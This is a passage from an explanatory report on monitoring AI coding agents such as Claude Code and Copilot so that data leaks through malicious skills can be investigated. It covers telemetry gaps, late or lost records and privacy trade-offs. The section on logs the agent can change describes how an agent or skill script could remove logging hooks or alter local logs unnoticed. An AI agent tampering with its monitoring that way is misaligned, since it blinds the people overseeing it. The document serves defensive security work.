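The largest gap in the agent's own logs is what `draw.py` does while it runs. Claude Code can record the command that started the script and the text it printed, but not what the script did in between. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes commands an identifier that a script can use to add its own steps to the trace. A malicious author has no reason to write a script that does this, so the company needs a record from outside the agent, such as the sandbox's log of files and connections.

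Long sessions can also leave a gap because Claude Code, by default, cuts each exported model request at 61,440 characters. The full request would include the text of all three skills. At about four characters per token, the limit is some 15,000 tokens, so three skills at the recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens each would leave no room for the conversation. An administrator can raise the limit if the collector accepts longer records. Claude Code exports shell commands in full when tool details are on, so an investigator can still rely on those.

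Records can also arrive late or disappear. Claude Code sends its events every five seconds by default, but the record of a Codex session that leaked data might not reach GitLab's dashboard until more than 20 minutes later. If somebody wipes the laptop before then, the record may never arrive. Claude Code deletes its local session transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that learns of a leak six weeks later depends on what it exported at the time.

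### Logs the agent can change

A session record becomes immutable only after GitLab receives it. An early version of GitLab's setup command wrote the Claude Code hooks to a settings file in the developer's home folder. An agent with the developer's privileges can usually edit that file, and so can a script in a skill. If either removed the hooks, the dashboard would keep accurate copies of old sessions but receive nothing about new ones. GitLab's setup tool includes a command that checks the installation, and an administrator could run it on a schedule.

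The same weakness affects logs that stay on the computer. Claude Code can avoid the length limit by writing full requests to a local folder, and Copilot can write its records to a local file. Unless the company restricts access to these files, a harmful skill may be able to alter them before anyone collects them. If Copilot's file export fails, it reports an error and the session continues, much as Hermes makes an edit even when it can't write the change log. Sending records promptly to a server where neither the agent nor the employee can change them protects them much better.

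Administrators can set the export destination centrally. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) announced this for Copilot in July, along with control over whether the export includes prompts and responses. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* states that users can't override these settings, but Microsoft warns that some environment variables still can in the Copilot Chat extension. Microsoft's account is more specific, so it is safer to remove conflicting variables from managed computers, as Microsoft advises. In Claude Code, a managed destination stops developers from redirecting the logs, but they can still switch off an export unless the administrator also locks the setting that selects it.

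Since a disabled logger sends no warning, the company has to look for missing records. One way is to compare its log with Anthropic's daily figures. If Anthropic reports 40 uses of a skill and the log has 31, some sessions probably went unlogged. Anthropic may revise its figures by a few percent, so a gap of one or two would mean little.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

The settings that help most in an investigation also collect the most private material. Claude Code's full requests contain the whole conversation, including the contents of files the agent read. In the earlier example of the HR employee, logging them would copy the salary slides into the log store, outside the HR system. If a script prints a password, the log may contain it too. Anyone who breaks into the log store gets the secrets of many sessions.

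These risks are a good reason to leave content out by default, as Claude Code and Copilot do. GitLab limits the dashboard to group owners and people with a special role, which reduces the number of readers but not the amount of material at risk.

A company can record which version of a skill an agent loaded without storing any prompts. A hook that an administrator controls can compute a content hash of the skill's folder each time the agent loads it and send the hash to the log, while the company keeps one copy of each version. For the leak above, the company could use the logged hash to find the exact `chart-maker` files for the replay, including the script. A log of prompts would contain the script only if the model had read it.

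Investigators can't find a prompt injection in a complaint from hashes alone, so some investigations will still need the full conversation. One compromise is to keep names, hashes and commands for a year but full conversations for only a few weeks, and to require a second person's approval to open a conversation. Commands need protection too, because they can contain file names, addresses and keys.

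### Detection, investigation and prevention

An execution log can help investigators after a leak, but it can arrive too late to stop one. At 20 megabits per second, sending 4 MB takes under two seconds. Claude Code records a command's result only after the command finishes, and may wait another five seconds to export it, so the data has already been sent by the time the record arrives. Preventing the upload requires a control that acts before the data is sent, such as a sandbox that cannot reach the destination address, or a hook that checks each command and can block it before it runs.

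Detection works better on the warning signs of a leak. Claude Code's export shows when an employee installs a plugin from an unofficial marketplace or a session switches to a mode that skips permission prompts. An alert on either event could reach the security team hours or days before any data leaves, and neither alert requires storing prompts. Anthropic supplies only the events, so the company has to write the alerts in its own SIEM. The company still needs the automatic search described in the previous section for skills copied by hand, such as `chart-maker`.
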